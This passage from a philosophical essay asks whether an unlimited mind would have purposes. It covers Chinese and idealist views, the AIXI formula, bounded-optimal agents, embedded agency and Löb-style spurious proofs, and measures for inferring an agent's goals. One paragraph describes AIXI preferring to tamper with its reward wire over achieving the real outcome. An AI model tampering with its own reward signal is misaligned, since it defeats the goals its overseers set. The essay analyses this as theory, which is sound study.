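In another supplement, Ziporyn (2025), in *World Without Anaxagoras*, looks for similar ideas in China. He argues that Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists there all give the highest place to *wuwei*, or acting without deliberate intention. The sage-king Shun, according to the *Analects* of Confucius, governed by sitting respectfully in the proper place and facing south. Several Chinese schools did speak of a universal mind, but in Ziporyn's reading none of them thought that it planned the world:

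| School or thinker | The universal mind, according to Ziporyn |
|---|---|
| Early Chan (Zen) Buddhists | Pure awareness that responds as a mirror does, with no intentions |
| Zhu Xi, twelfth-century Confucian | A drive to produce things, which becomes explicitly intentional only when something obstructs it |
| Wang Yangming, Confucian who died in 1529 | Awareness that takes up and drops purposes as situations change, with no overriding goal |

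Only the Chan mind clearly has no purposes. Wang's has many but lacks a final one. A mind can also have purposes without thinking about them explicitly, and Zhu Xi's is like a good typist, who thinks about the keys only when one sticks. She still hits them intentionally, and if asked why, she could say that she was writing a letter.

Bernardo Kastrup, a present-day idealist, argues in *The Idea of the World* (2019) that there is one universal consciousness and that individual people are split-off parts of it. He compares them to the personalities of a patient with dissociative identity disorder, which may not know one another's thoughts. Kastrup thinks the universal mind has experiences but does not reflect on them, so it acts by instinct and makes no plans. He takes the regularity of the laws of nature as a sign of this instinct. In his view, the ability to reflect evolved later, in living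 things.

Regularity is weak evidence that Kastrup's universal mind acts on instinct rather than by planning, because Leibniz's God, who plans everything, would also act regularly. Instinct doesn't rule out purpose either. A cat creeping towards a bird acts on instinct, but it is creeping in order to catch the bird. Kastrup's universal mind could have purposes of this kind, unless it wants nothing.

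Philip Goff, another philosopher who thinks consciousness is found throughout nature, does believe in a cosmic purpose. But *Consciousness all the way down* (Curran, 2024) reports that his argument also relies on the claim that the universe is fine-tuned for life. Someone who accepted universal consciousness but rejected fine-tuning would not reach his conclusion by this argument.

### Ziporyn's case against an ultimate purpose

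Most of these writers say only that the highest reality *need* not have purposes, but Ziporyn (2024), in *Experiments in Mystical Atheism*, argues that it can't have them. He traces the mistake of thinking it does to the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras, who put a mind with intentions at the source of everything. About a century earlier, Anaximander had called the source the unlimited, without positing such a mind.

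Ziporyn's central complaint is that purposes exclude. Anyone who aims at one thing is not aiming at its alternatives, and has to treat whatever doesn't serve the aim as an obstacle, a waste or a tool. He takes an infinite reality to leave nothing out, and concludes that a purposive mind can't be infinite. He also claims that purposelessness doesn't exclude purposes, since creatures with purposes, such as staying alive, can still arise in a world that nobody intended. But if everything in a world serves a purpose, nothing in it can be purposeless.

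Ziporyn also thinks that to be a person is to have a body and surroundings that one only partly controls. A child who thinks of the towel on her chair as a person supposes that it is pleased when she folds it and upset when she drops it, but the towel has no control over being a towel. A river god likewise depends on the state of the river, and even Zeus, when he changed shape to seduce somebody, had to choose a shape that would work. The God of monotheism made everything and controls all of it, so "God does not sneeze", as Ziporyn writes. He concludes that such a God has purposes and control without really being a person.

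In a review of Brook Ziporyn's *Experiments in Mystical Atheism*, Hans Van Eyghen (2025) reports a further argument from the book. Ziporyn thinks a purpose is always a striving for something else, so God can't be his own purpose. Since God can't have a purpose outside himself either, the idea of a purpose for everything breaks down.

Van Eyghen replies that older theologians did explain how God could be his own purpose. Some said that the Father, Son and Holy Spirit find their purpose in one another, and Calvinists have often said that God's purpose is to glorify himself. Others, including Hegel, thought that creation reveals a purpose already hidden in God. Van Eyghen admits that these accounts may face the old problem of whether a purpose implies a lack, but thinks they show that it is not obviously impossible for God to be his own purpose. The answer about the Trinity at least gives God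 somebody to love before there is a world, which Aquinas's solitary giver did not have.

He adds that a theist could concede that everything in creation has a purpose but God does not. He worries that this would bring God close to Ziporyn's purposeless reality. The concession seems smaller than that, because God could still act for many purposes without existing for one. A carpenter is not *for* anything in the way that a chair is for sitting on, but she still makes chairs for people to sit on.

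Ziporyn also expects the reply that he is attacking a crude picture of God. Many theologians say that God is beyond description and that "mind" and "will" are only metaphors. In *Monotheist Negative Theology, and Why It Doesn’t Help Much*, he asks why they chose these metaphors. Pseudo-Dionysius, a Christian writer from around 500, denied that any word describes God, but he also held that it is truer to call God life and goodness than to call him air or stone. The Daoist classic *Daodejing* instead compares ultimate reality to water, which takes any shape and controls nothing. Ziporyn thinks the Christian version still tells people to submit to a purpose, even if nobody can say what it is. This criticism seems fair against theologians who treat God's will as only a metaphor, but it doesn't affect Alston, who thought that part of what we mean by "intention" is literally true of God.

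A theist can also say that control without resistance is still control. When someone runs through a tune in her head, nothing resists her, and she can change the key or stop whenever she likes. It would be strange to say that she had less control over it than over a tune she was struggling to play on a stiff piano. Ziporyn can accept this, since he already grants that the God of monotheism controls things. But he denies that a being who controls everything could be a person, and to answer him the theist needs Lotze's claim that a sense of self comes from feeling and not from meeting resistance. If Lotze is right, a God who controlled everything could still have a sense of self. Ziporyn's examples show that the persons we know have bodies they can't fully control, but Lotze would call this one of the ways we fall short.

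The argument about exclusion depends on what "infinite" means. If God is infinite only in certain respects, as Oppy suggested, he can have definite aims and still have unlimited power and knowledge. Ziporyn may reply that this is a lesser infinity, but few theists have claimed that God is infinite in the sense of excluding nothing.

A purposive God also may not have to give everything a purpose. A gardener may fence off a corner and let anything grow there. She has a purpose in leaving it wild, but none for the nettle that comes up. Ziporyn would probably say that the nettle now serves her plan to have a wild corner. He makes a similar complaint about the Christian doctrine that God became human, in which, he says, even a weeping and bleeding body becomes a tool. An all-knowing gardener would also foresee the nettle, but foreseeing something is not the same as intending it. If that distinction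 holds for God, his world can contain things that he expected but had no purpose for.

Ziporyn appeals to experience as well as argument. He thinks states of absorption, in which people enjoy something for its own sake and feel connected to everything else, reveal a reality without purpose. Van Eyghen expects a stalemate, because theists have their own mystical experiences and can say that what seems purposeless to us is part of a purpose we don't know about. It is hard to see how an experience could settle this, since someone absorbed in a game isn't thinking about its purpose, whether or not it has one.

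### Awareness and purpose apart

These positions give different answers about whether the highest reality is aware and whether it has purposes:

| View | Is it aware? | Does it have purposes? |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas's God | Yes | Yes, to share his goodness |
| Fichte's moral order | Not as a person is | None that it consciously holds |
| Lotze's God | Yes, and the only complete person | Yes |
| Bradley's and Bosanquet's Absolute | Yes, it includes all experience | No, though its parts do |
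| McTaggart's Absolute | Only its members are | Only its members do |
| Royce's Absolute | Yes | Yes, all of them fulfilled |
| Schopenhauer's will | No, except in some animals | It strives, but with no final aim |
| Non-dual Brahman | Yes | No |
| Kastrup's universal mind | Yes, but it does not reflect | No plans, though perhaps drives |
| Ziporyn's ultimate reality | Not as a mind that knows and plans | No, though purposes arise within it |

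Awareness without purpose seems possible. The person listening to the rain has it for a few minutes, and nothing in the idea of awareness explains why it would have to end. She doesn't show that a mind could be like this permanently, because she will soon want breakfast, but she will want it because her body needs food, not because she is aware. Aquinas's argument for a will applies to her only if she understands the rain, or something else, as good. Even then, she can be content with it without pursuing anything. To have a purpose, she must also favour something that depends on what she does. If she thinks that the rain is about to ruin the washing and that she could bring the washing in, it is hard to see how she could care about it and have no reason to get up.

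Whether there can be purpose without awareness depends on what "purpose" means. A spider's web has a function even if nobody is aware of it. By Anscombe's standard, having a function is not enough for an intention, because an agent who acts intentionally knows what it is doing. Davidson's account requires a belief and a pro-attitude that cause the action, but it doesn't require either to be conscious. Suppose a sleepwalker takes the key from its hook, unlocks the back door and goes into the garden. He seems to have taken the key to open the door. If he was aware of nothing, then either he had a purpose without awareness or he only moved as a man with a purpose would.

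## What do mathematical models of an unlimited agent show?

It is hard to say whether the sleepwalker had a purpose, partly because nobody knows what he was aware of. Computer scientists who study ideal agents leave awareness out and define an agent by how it turns information into actions. They then try to prove what such an agent would do.

AIXI is the best-known of these agents. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes it as an agent with unlimited computing power that does not know what kind of world it is in. It considers every world a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

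Hutter thought unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because nobody has said exactly what problem a driver has to solve. He offered AIXI as a way to state all such problems at once.

### The formula

The agent lives for a fixed number of steps. At each step it acts, and the world sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice at step *k* like this:

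$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_k$ | The agent's action at step *k* |
| $o_k$, $r_k$ | The observation and the reward that follow it |
| $m$ | The last step of the agent's life |
| $q$ | A program that might be generating the world |
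| $U$ | A universal computer, which can run any program |
| $\ell(q)$ | The length of the program in bits |
| $2^{-\ell(q)}$ | The program's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| $\sum$ | Add up over all the possibilities |
| $\max$ | Take the value of the best action |
| $\arg\max$ | Take the best action itself |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each possible course of events, the last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce it, given the agent's actions. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The sums that alternate with maxima average over what the world might send back, and the maxima give the agent's best response to each observation.

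### Two buttons

Suppose the agent lives for two steps and can press a green or a red button at each. For simplicity, suppose also that only two programs could be generating its world. The first is two bits long, and in its world green always gives a reward of 4 and red gives nothing. The second is three bits long, and in its world green gives 4 and red gives 10. The programs have weights of 1/4 and 1/8, so the agent treats the first world as twice as likely.

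| Plan | Reward in the first world | Reward in the second world | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, then green | 8 | 8 | 8/4 + 8/8 = 3 |
| Green, then red | 4 | 14 | 4/4 + 14/8 = 2.75 |
| Red, then whichever now looks better | 4 | 20 | 4/4 + 20/8 = 3.5 |

The agent presses red first. If red gives a reward of 10, it presses red again. If red gives nothing, it rules out the second program and presses green. If it had only one step, it would have pressed green, because 4 × 3/8 is more than 10 × 1/8. So although the formula contains no term for curiosity, the agent gives up some expected reward now to find out which world it is in.

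AIXI has unlimited computation but limited knowledge. In the first world this agent ends up with 4, while an agent that pressed green twice without thinking would have got 8. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that other agents can get more reward than AIXI in some worlds. It claims that no other agent does better on average over all computable worlds, when the average uses AIXI's own weights.

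Those weights depend on the programming language. In a language where the second program took five bits, its weight would be 1/32. Pressing green twice would then score 2.25 and trying red first 1.625, so the agent would press green twice and die without learning what red does. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists often regard the choice of language as unimportant in the long run, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. They add that the choice may matter in practice.

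### Where the goal comes from

Hutter makes the reward part of what the agent receives from the world because, he says, humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI learns what brings rewards, but no step in its calculation could show that someone is rewarding the wrong thing. It would break a window if it expected that to bring the most reward.

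More computing power would not change this. *Supermachines and Superminds* (Steinhart, 2003) describes game players whose goals come from a table that assigns a number to each final position. White's table assigns +1 to positions White has won and −1 to positions White has lost, and Black's table reverses these values. Two equally powerful minds could play from these tables and want opposite things.

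Some researchers have designed agents that follow a built-in drive and need no external reward. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) mentions several of these drives, including "empowerment", which makes an agent seek as much control over its environment as possible. But somebody still has to choose the drive, and the agent's calculations do not show that control is worth having.

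If we delete the rewards from AIXI, it becomes an excellent predictor with no basis for choosing an action. It resembles Lotze's spirit, which knew everything but had no preferences. If we keep the rewards but make them all equal, every action ties for best. Hutter suggests breaking ties by taking whichever action comes first in alphabetical order, so AIXI would have no difficulty choosing between al-Ghazali's two dates.

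The argument from need fits AIXI better than it fitted Ines. Unlike someone who wants the stranger to recover, AIXI would take the false-memory pill. Suppose it gets a reward of 5 when the stranger recovers, but could get 6 by tampering with the wire that delivers the reward. Its formula ranks tampering higher. Avicenna thought that any purpose an agent achieves must be a gain for that agent, and this is true of AIXI because it pursues only the reward it receives.

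### Deciding again at every step

After red gives no reward, AIXI does the whole calculation again with the new observation included, rather than looking up an earlier decision about what to do in that case. Hutter notes that AIXI uses the policy it works out at a given step only for that step's action. AIXI therefore has nothing like Bratman's future-directed intentions. With a fixed lifespan, lacking them makes no difference to what it does, because recalculating leads to the same action it would have planned.

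This can change if the agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, which Hutter also allows, instead of to the end of its life. A bottle of wine might give a reward of 5 if the agent opens it today, 6 tomorrow, 7 the day after, and so on. An agent that considers only today and tomorrow will always prefer to wait until tomorrow, so it will never open the bottle, however much computing power it has. A person in this position could decide to open the bottle on Friday and stick to it. Intentions can therefore be useful to an agent that is short-sighted, as well as to one that thinks slowly.

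### The best program for a particular machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian objected to defining the ideal agent as one that always takes the best action. Working out the best action takes time, and in any interesting environment the world will have changed before the agent finishes. A computer might find the perfect chess move by searching every possible continuation, but it would lose the game on time long before it completed the search.

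They proposed choosing the best *program* for a given machine instead of the best action:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the set of environments it may face, and *V* is how well a program does on average in those environments. A program that meets this standard is "bounded optimal". At least one such program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

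In one of their examples, a machine can reach a decision by three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have a quality of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the machine must act after 6 seconds, it should use the 5-second method. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the 7-second method alone would be ready only 30 per cent of the time and would score 0.21 on average, while the 5-second method would be ready half the time and score 0.25. The best program leaves out the slowest method if it is too often late, even though that method gives the best answers.

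The ideal chess program for a small computer may look nothing like a slowed-down version of perfect play. It might also store plans, for the reasons Bratman gave. If so, future-directed intentions would be part of what makes a limited agent ideal.

Russell and Subramanian also define the goal differently, using a utility function that assigns a number to a whole history of the world, whatever the agent perceives. This function can therefore count the stranger's recovery as a success without counting a false report of it as one. AIXI is self-regarding because Hutter chose to put the reward into its input, and other mathematical agents need not be.

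But in this model the goal may not be the agent's own. Russell and Subramanian say that the utility function is "external to the agent and its environment" and that a program need not represent it. One of their examples is a machine that reads addresses and sends letters to the right bins. It can do this very well without representing the goal that letters should reach the right bins. Its purpose belongs to the people who built it, just as the arrow's purpose in Aquinas's example belongs to the archer.

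### When the agent is part of its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, and he can hold the whole game in his mind. Nothing in the game can damage his brain or change how he thinks. But Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect, and it is bigger than she is, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same materials as everything else, and her choice of action is itself a fact about the world.

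AIXI cannot consider that it might be like Emmy. Its formula adds up the weights of programs according to what they produce, and some programs run for ever without producing anything. No program can tell in every case which ones these are, and none can do exactly what AIXI does. AIXI considers only worlds that programs can generate, so it cannot consider a world that contains AIXI.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an AIXI facing another AIXI has no hypothesis that correctly describes its environment. The theorem that its predictions will eventually become accurate therefore no longer applies.

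A God who is not part of the world he made would be more like Alexei than Emmy. But he would still have to think about himself, and that alone would cause the next problem.

### Five dollars or ten

A program has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. It has access to its own code and the code of its tiny universe, which pays 5 if the program outputs 5 and 10 if it outputs 10. The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I output 5, I get *x*, and if I output 10, I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

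Demski and Garrabrant show that the program takes the five if it searches for long enough, although one would expect it to take the ten. Let P be the sentence "If the program outputs 5, it gets 5, and if it outputs 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. Then the program will find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and output 5.
2. In that case the universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
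3. The program does not output 10. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The program's own proof system is strong enough to prove this.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P.
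6. So there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the five dollars.

Löb's theorem implies that the supposition in the first step is true. Whenever a system can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the sentence itself.

Everything the program proves is true. Because it does not output 10, it is true in the logician's sense that if it outputs 10 it gets nothing, and also that if it outputs 10 it gets a million dollars. The program goes wrong because it treats this kind of "if" as information about what *would* happen. Demski and Garrabrant call its proof a "spurious proof".

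Probability theory has a similar gap. The probability of a payment given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Philosophers have argued that nobody can decide to do what they already know they will do. This program does settle on an option, but it chooses badly because it uses a conclusion about itself as a reason. A God who knows what he will do only because he intends to do it would avoid this mistake, since his comparison of the options would not depend on that knowledge. But he would still need to compare them. If Leibniz's God necessarily makes the best world, he has to judge what the other worlds would have been like even though he could not have made them, and he cannot do this with the logician's "if".

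### Repairs that only partly work

The program is biased, because it outputs 5 when it finds a certain kind of proof and 10 by default. A fairer program would look for any proof about what each action leads to, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. In the simple universe, it takes the 10. But if the universe does the same thing in a more complicated way, the legitimate proof gets longer while the spurious one may stay short, so the program can find the spurious proof first and choose wrongly again.

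Another suggestion is that a real machine could never be certain of its own actions, because its hardware might fail. This removes the division by zero, but the agent's expectations may then be silly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane, in which case it would probably come to harm. So it expects that going right would be a disaster, and it may go left for that reason without having learned anything about the path on the right.

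A third approach makes the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It might then take the ten by accident and discover that it gets ten dollars. This often works, but doing something once at random can have different results from doing it as a policy. Suppose the agent wants a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would never hire an agent that stole regularly.

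People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who is sure she will take it may think she would have to be blind to take the five. This prediction is strange but harmless, because the five is worse anyway. Nobody has yet explained exactly what people do that the program fails to do.

### Agents that can predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct way of putting AIXI into its world. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions, observations and rewards as a single sequence. They examined it in about the simplest world possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and gets that number as its reward. Joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliable for at least one sequence of actions, while ordinary AIXI's predictor learns the rule linking action to reward whatever the actions are. No computer could generate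 the problematic sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it.

A more successful method gives programs access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what other programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer at random, with equal chances of yes and no. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that a single oracle can answer every such question consistently.

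With this device, an ideal predictor can make predictions about itself. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that such a predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of what happens. For example, it learns that every second digit repeats the one before, even if no computer could generate the other digits. Joint AIXI failed on this same pattern, with actions as the first digit of each pair and rewards as the second.

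Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, and a related device of their own, to build agents that reason about whole universes that contain them. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as what will happen to it. If it plays against an exact copy of itself, it can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's. It therefore cooperates in a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

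Their agent must give every possible action a probability above zero to avoid dividing by zero. This makes its expectations well defined, but the agent on the left-hand path also had well-defined expectations.

Meulemans and colleagues also describe Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that Elliot Catt and others introduced in 2023. It chooses only its next action carefully and relies on a prediction of its own behaviour for everything after that. Like an intention, this prediction lets the agent act now on the basis of what it expects to do later. But it doesn't commit the agent to doing it, and if the agent behaves differently tomorrow, it will revise the prediction.

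### From models to minds

A proof about a model can show that a description is consistent. The results on reflective oracles show that an ideal predictor can belong to the world it predicts without contradiction, which was not obvious. They do not show that an agent can be certain in advance of everything it will do. For example, the most anyone could know in advance about the program that contradicts its oracle is that it has an even chance of outputting 1.

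Models can also reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed. The program that took five dollars followed a precise version of "It considers what would happen if it did each thing, and does the best." That sounds like a complete description of an ideal agent, but it must depend on an unstated assumption about what "what would happen if" means.

AIXI pursues a single goal because Hutter defined it that way, so it is not evidence that an unlimited mind would have a purpose. Showing that other minds would also pursue a single goal requires a separate argument, such as that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it had a utility function.

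Actual machines are also very different from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build an engine. They think training a large model to predict text may approximate AIXI's predicting half, but they leave open how closely today's AI agents approximate its planning half. They also say even a superintelligent AI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

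Anyone can work out with pencil and paper what the agent with the two buttons will do. The calculation will show that pressing red is the best way to get a high reward, but the sheet of paper doesn't want a reward. A machine that did the same calculation and then pressed the button would be a better candidate for having a purpose. By Davidson's standard, it would need states that amount to believing that pressing red might give a reward of 10 and favouring that outcome, and those states would have to cause it to press the button.

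## How could we tell what a mind far beyond ours intends?

We can learn the goal of the machine with the two buttons by finding the reward in its formula, but most minds don't come with a formula. Theologians who wanted to know God's aims could rely only on the world, scripture and their own reasoning. Engineers who train a large AI system can't look up its goals in its code either.

### Looking for God's ends

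René Descartes thought that nobody should try to find out God's purposes, though he did not deny that God had them. In a passage that Oliva (2019) quotes in *Spinoza's critique of final causes*, he argued that his own nature was weak and limited while God's was infinite, so God could do countless things whose causes Descartes could not hope to grasp. He concluded that explanations by purpose were useless in physics and that it would be rash to look for "the impenetrable ends of God".

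Descartes's contemporary Pierre Gassendi objected that some of God's purposes seem obvious, since anyone who looks at the valves of the heart can see what they are for. Descartes replied that all of God's purposes are equally hidden.

But in the same work, the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes did claim to know something about God's will. He argued that God does not want to deceive us, because wanting to deceive is a sign of malice or weakness and a perfect being has neither. He reasoned from God's nature, without examining anything God had made. An inference like this is only as good as its initial description of the mind, and it shows only what the mind does not intend.

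Maimonides thought we could say little about God except what God is not. In his view, to call God wise is only to deny that God is ignorant, and words such as "knowledge" and "purpose" mean something different when we apply them to God. He did allow people to describe God's actions, though. When they see how well nature provides for an embryo, they call God merciful, because a human who took such care would be acting out of mercy. Maimonides thought the word described the care, not a feeling behind it. By this rule, he can deny that God ever acts in vain, but his claim that God intended to create everything that could exist is less informative than it sounds.

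Aquinas found this too strict, because believers who call God good mean more than that God is not bad. He held that such words apply to God by analogy, with a meaning that differs from their ordinary one but is connected to it. We call a diet healthy, for example, because it produces health in people. (Alston went further and argued that part of the meaning of "intention" is exactly the same for God and for us.) Since Aquinas thought the goodness of creatures was a likeness of God's, he could say that God truly wills what is good, even though nobody can imagine what it is like for God to will it. But he held that we can know what depends on God's free choice alone only if God tells us. So reason might show that God acts for the sake of goodness, but not why God created some kinds of creatures and not others.

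The believers Spinoza criticised used a much worse method. They gave the maker of the world motives like their own, and when storms, earthquakes and diseases came, they decided the gods were angry. In a passage Oliva quotes, Spinoza points out that these disasters struck the devout and the wicked alike, which should have counted against the theory. People kept it anyway, and said the judgements of the gods were beyond human understanding. Descartes also said God was beyond his understanding, but he therefore made no claims about God's ends, while the believers used the idea to protect claims they had already made.

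### Ascribing goals in order to predict

One way to avoid the believers' mistake is to keep an ascribed goal only as long as it helps predict what happens. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea and called it the intentional stance. *Minds and Bodies* (Peterson, 1997) describes it as one of three ways to predict what a system will do.

We could take the physical stance towards a chess computer and use the laws of physics to work out what every part of its circuits will do next. We could take the design stance and study its program. Or we could take the intentional stance, suppose that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger, and expect it to move the queen. This is far less work. Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer *really* wants anything.

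He would treat the sleepwalker who unlocked the back door the same way. If we suppose the man wants to get into the garden, we can predict that he will try the side door when he finds the back door bolted. If he does, the ascription is a good one, regardless of what he was aware of.

Peterson suggests taking this stance towards God. He thinks that a mind depends on a brain or something like one, so God can't have a mind in the usual sense. But believers can still treat God as an agent with purposes if they stop trying to compare God's mind with ours. This is close to what Maimonides said about mercy. Peterson asks only that God's purposes help believers explain their world, whereas Dennett's standard was prediction. It is hard to say what a believer could predict from these purposes, although if God wanted to protect the devout, they would presumably suffer fewer earthquakes.

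People who think about AI are also tempted to read human motives into it. Whitney (2025), in *How much like us?*, points out that God and AI systems are both "black boxes", whose workings we can't see, and that people attribute minds like their own to both. They have even credited very simple programs that produced readable text with understanding. The intentional stance gives some protection against this, because its predictions can turn out to be wrong.

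### Knowing who will win

A weak chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict her moves. If he could, he could play as well as she does. But he can predict that she will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has used this example to explain how we can know what outcome a more intelligent agent will reach without knowing how it will get there.

The prediction depends on knowing what she wants. Suppose she is playing her young nephew and has decided to let him win. She will almost certainly lose, and her skill will help her make the loss look real. A spectator who knew how strong she was but not what she had decided would confidently predict the wrong result. Yudkowsky's point lets us predict an outcome from a goal and an ability, but it doesn't help us find the goal.

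We can sometimes infer what a mind intends from the outcomes it brings about. Someone who had never heard of chess could watch a grandmaster play a hundred games, notice that they all ended with her opponent's king trapped, and guess that this was her aim. But this takes many games, and the spectator has to wait until they finish. In the middle of a single game, her moves could be misleading. If she gives up her queen to trap the king twelve moves later, a beginner will think she is trying to lose.

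Ordinary people's intentions are easier to infer, because we can usually see what their actions will lead to. When Nora opens the cupboard on a wet morning, we can guess that she wants her umbrella. We can't do this with a mind whose steps we don't understand. Theologians are worse off than the spectator, since they have only one world to observe and it hasn't ended.

### A mouse and some cheese

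The computer science paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure of how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. It can tell where the cheese is, and it moves one way or the other. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To find out how strongly it is directed at the cheese:

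1. Propose a goal, which here is getting the cheese.
2. Describe how a creature with that goal would behave at every level of competence. Assume nothing else about it, so that at each level its behaviour is as random as its success rate allows.
3. Find the level that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is a creature that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
4. Take the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to each thing the mouse did, and work out the average.
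5. Subtract the same average for someone who guesses at random.

$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

Other mice would get these scores:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The highest possible score for one choice between two directions is 0.69. An agent that makes more choices can score higher because it gives us more evidence.

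As in the chess example, someone has to propose the goal first. If nobody knows it, a computer can try many possible goals and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target area, the agents scored lower for the goal of reaching it, since hitting a large target is weak evidence of aiming. But the search over possible goals still found high scores. The agents always headed for the nearest part of the target, so "reach those few squares" predicted their behaviour better than the goal the researchers had set.

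It is also hard to tell means from ends with this measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant result only through a nearer one, it will score at least as high for the nearer result. Ines could help the stranger only by getting money to the hospital, so by this measure she would seem at least as interested in paying the hospital as in the stranger's health. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because we can find evidence of a goal without waiting for the distant result. But it is a problem if we want to know what she was paying for. To find out, we would have to break the link, for example by telling her that the hospital was going to keep her money and cancel the operation.

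An agent's score depends heavily on which results the researcher thinks of measuring. If the agent's own movements count as a possible goal, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score, for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it writes. But if the agent wants something nobody has thought of, its score may be misleadingly low. That is a serious limitation with a mind far beyond ours, which might want things we have no words for.

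### Can such a measure be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask what it would mean for a mouse to want a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any piece, or only an end to its hunger, and it might not bother if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat. We can always describe the goal more precisely, and the more precise description may fit the mouse's behaviour equally well. They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows how well a particular model fits the mouse, not a property of the mouse itself.

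They also think the mathematics becomes unworkable when agents respond to one another. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we can't settle what an agent intends by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so a goal has no standard internal sign. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow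 may be after cheese without having any concept of cheese.

The experiment with the networks is rather weak evidence, because the program had access only to their settings, not to the networks as they ran. A person who can't tell what a machine does from its wiring diagram may find out by switching it on.

Many of the questions about the mouse also have answers. An experimenter could swap the cheddar for cream cheese, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still came. If two descriptions of its goal imply different behaviour in some situation, we can try to create that situation. If they imply the same behaviour in every situation, it isn't clear what we lose by not choosing between them.

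A measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but two surveyors who use the same ruler should get the same answer. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and Rajcic and Søgaard say they don't consider such measures fundamentally misguided. So the two groups disagree less than Rajcic and Søgaard's title suggests.

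Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, without trying to say what the agents want. This is sensible, but we also need to know whether an agent will behave the same way outside the simulation, which is hard to judge without some idea of what it is trying to do.

### Looking inside a language model

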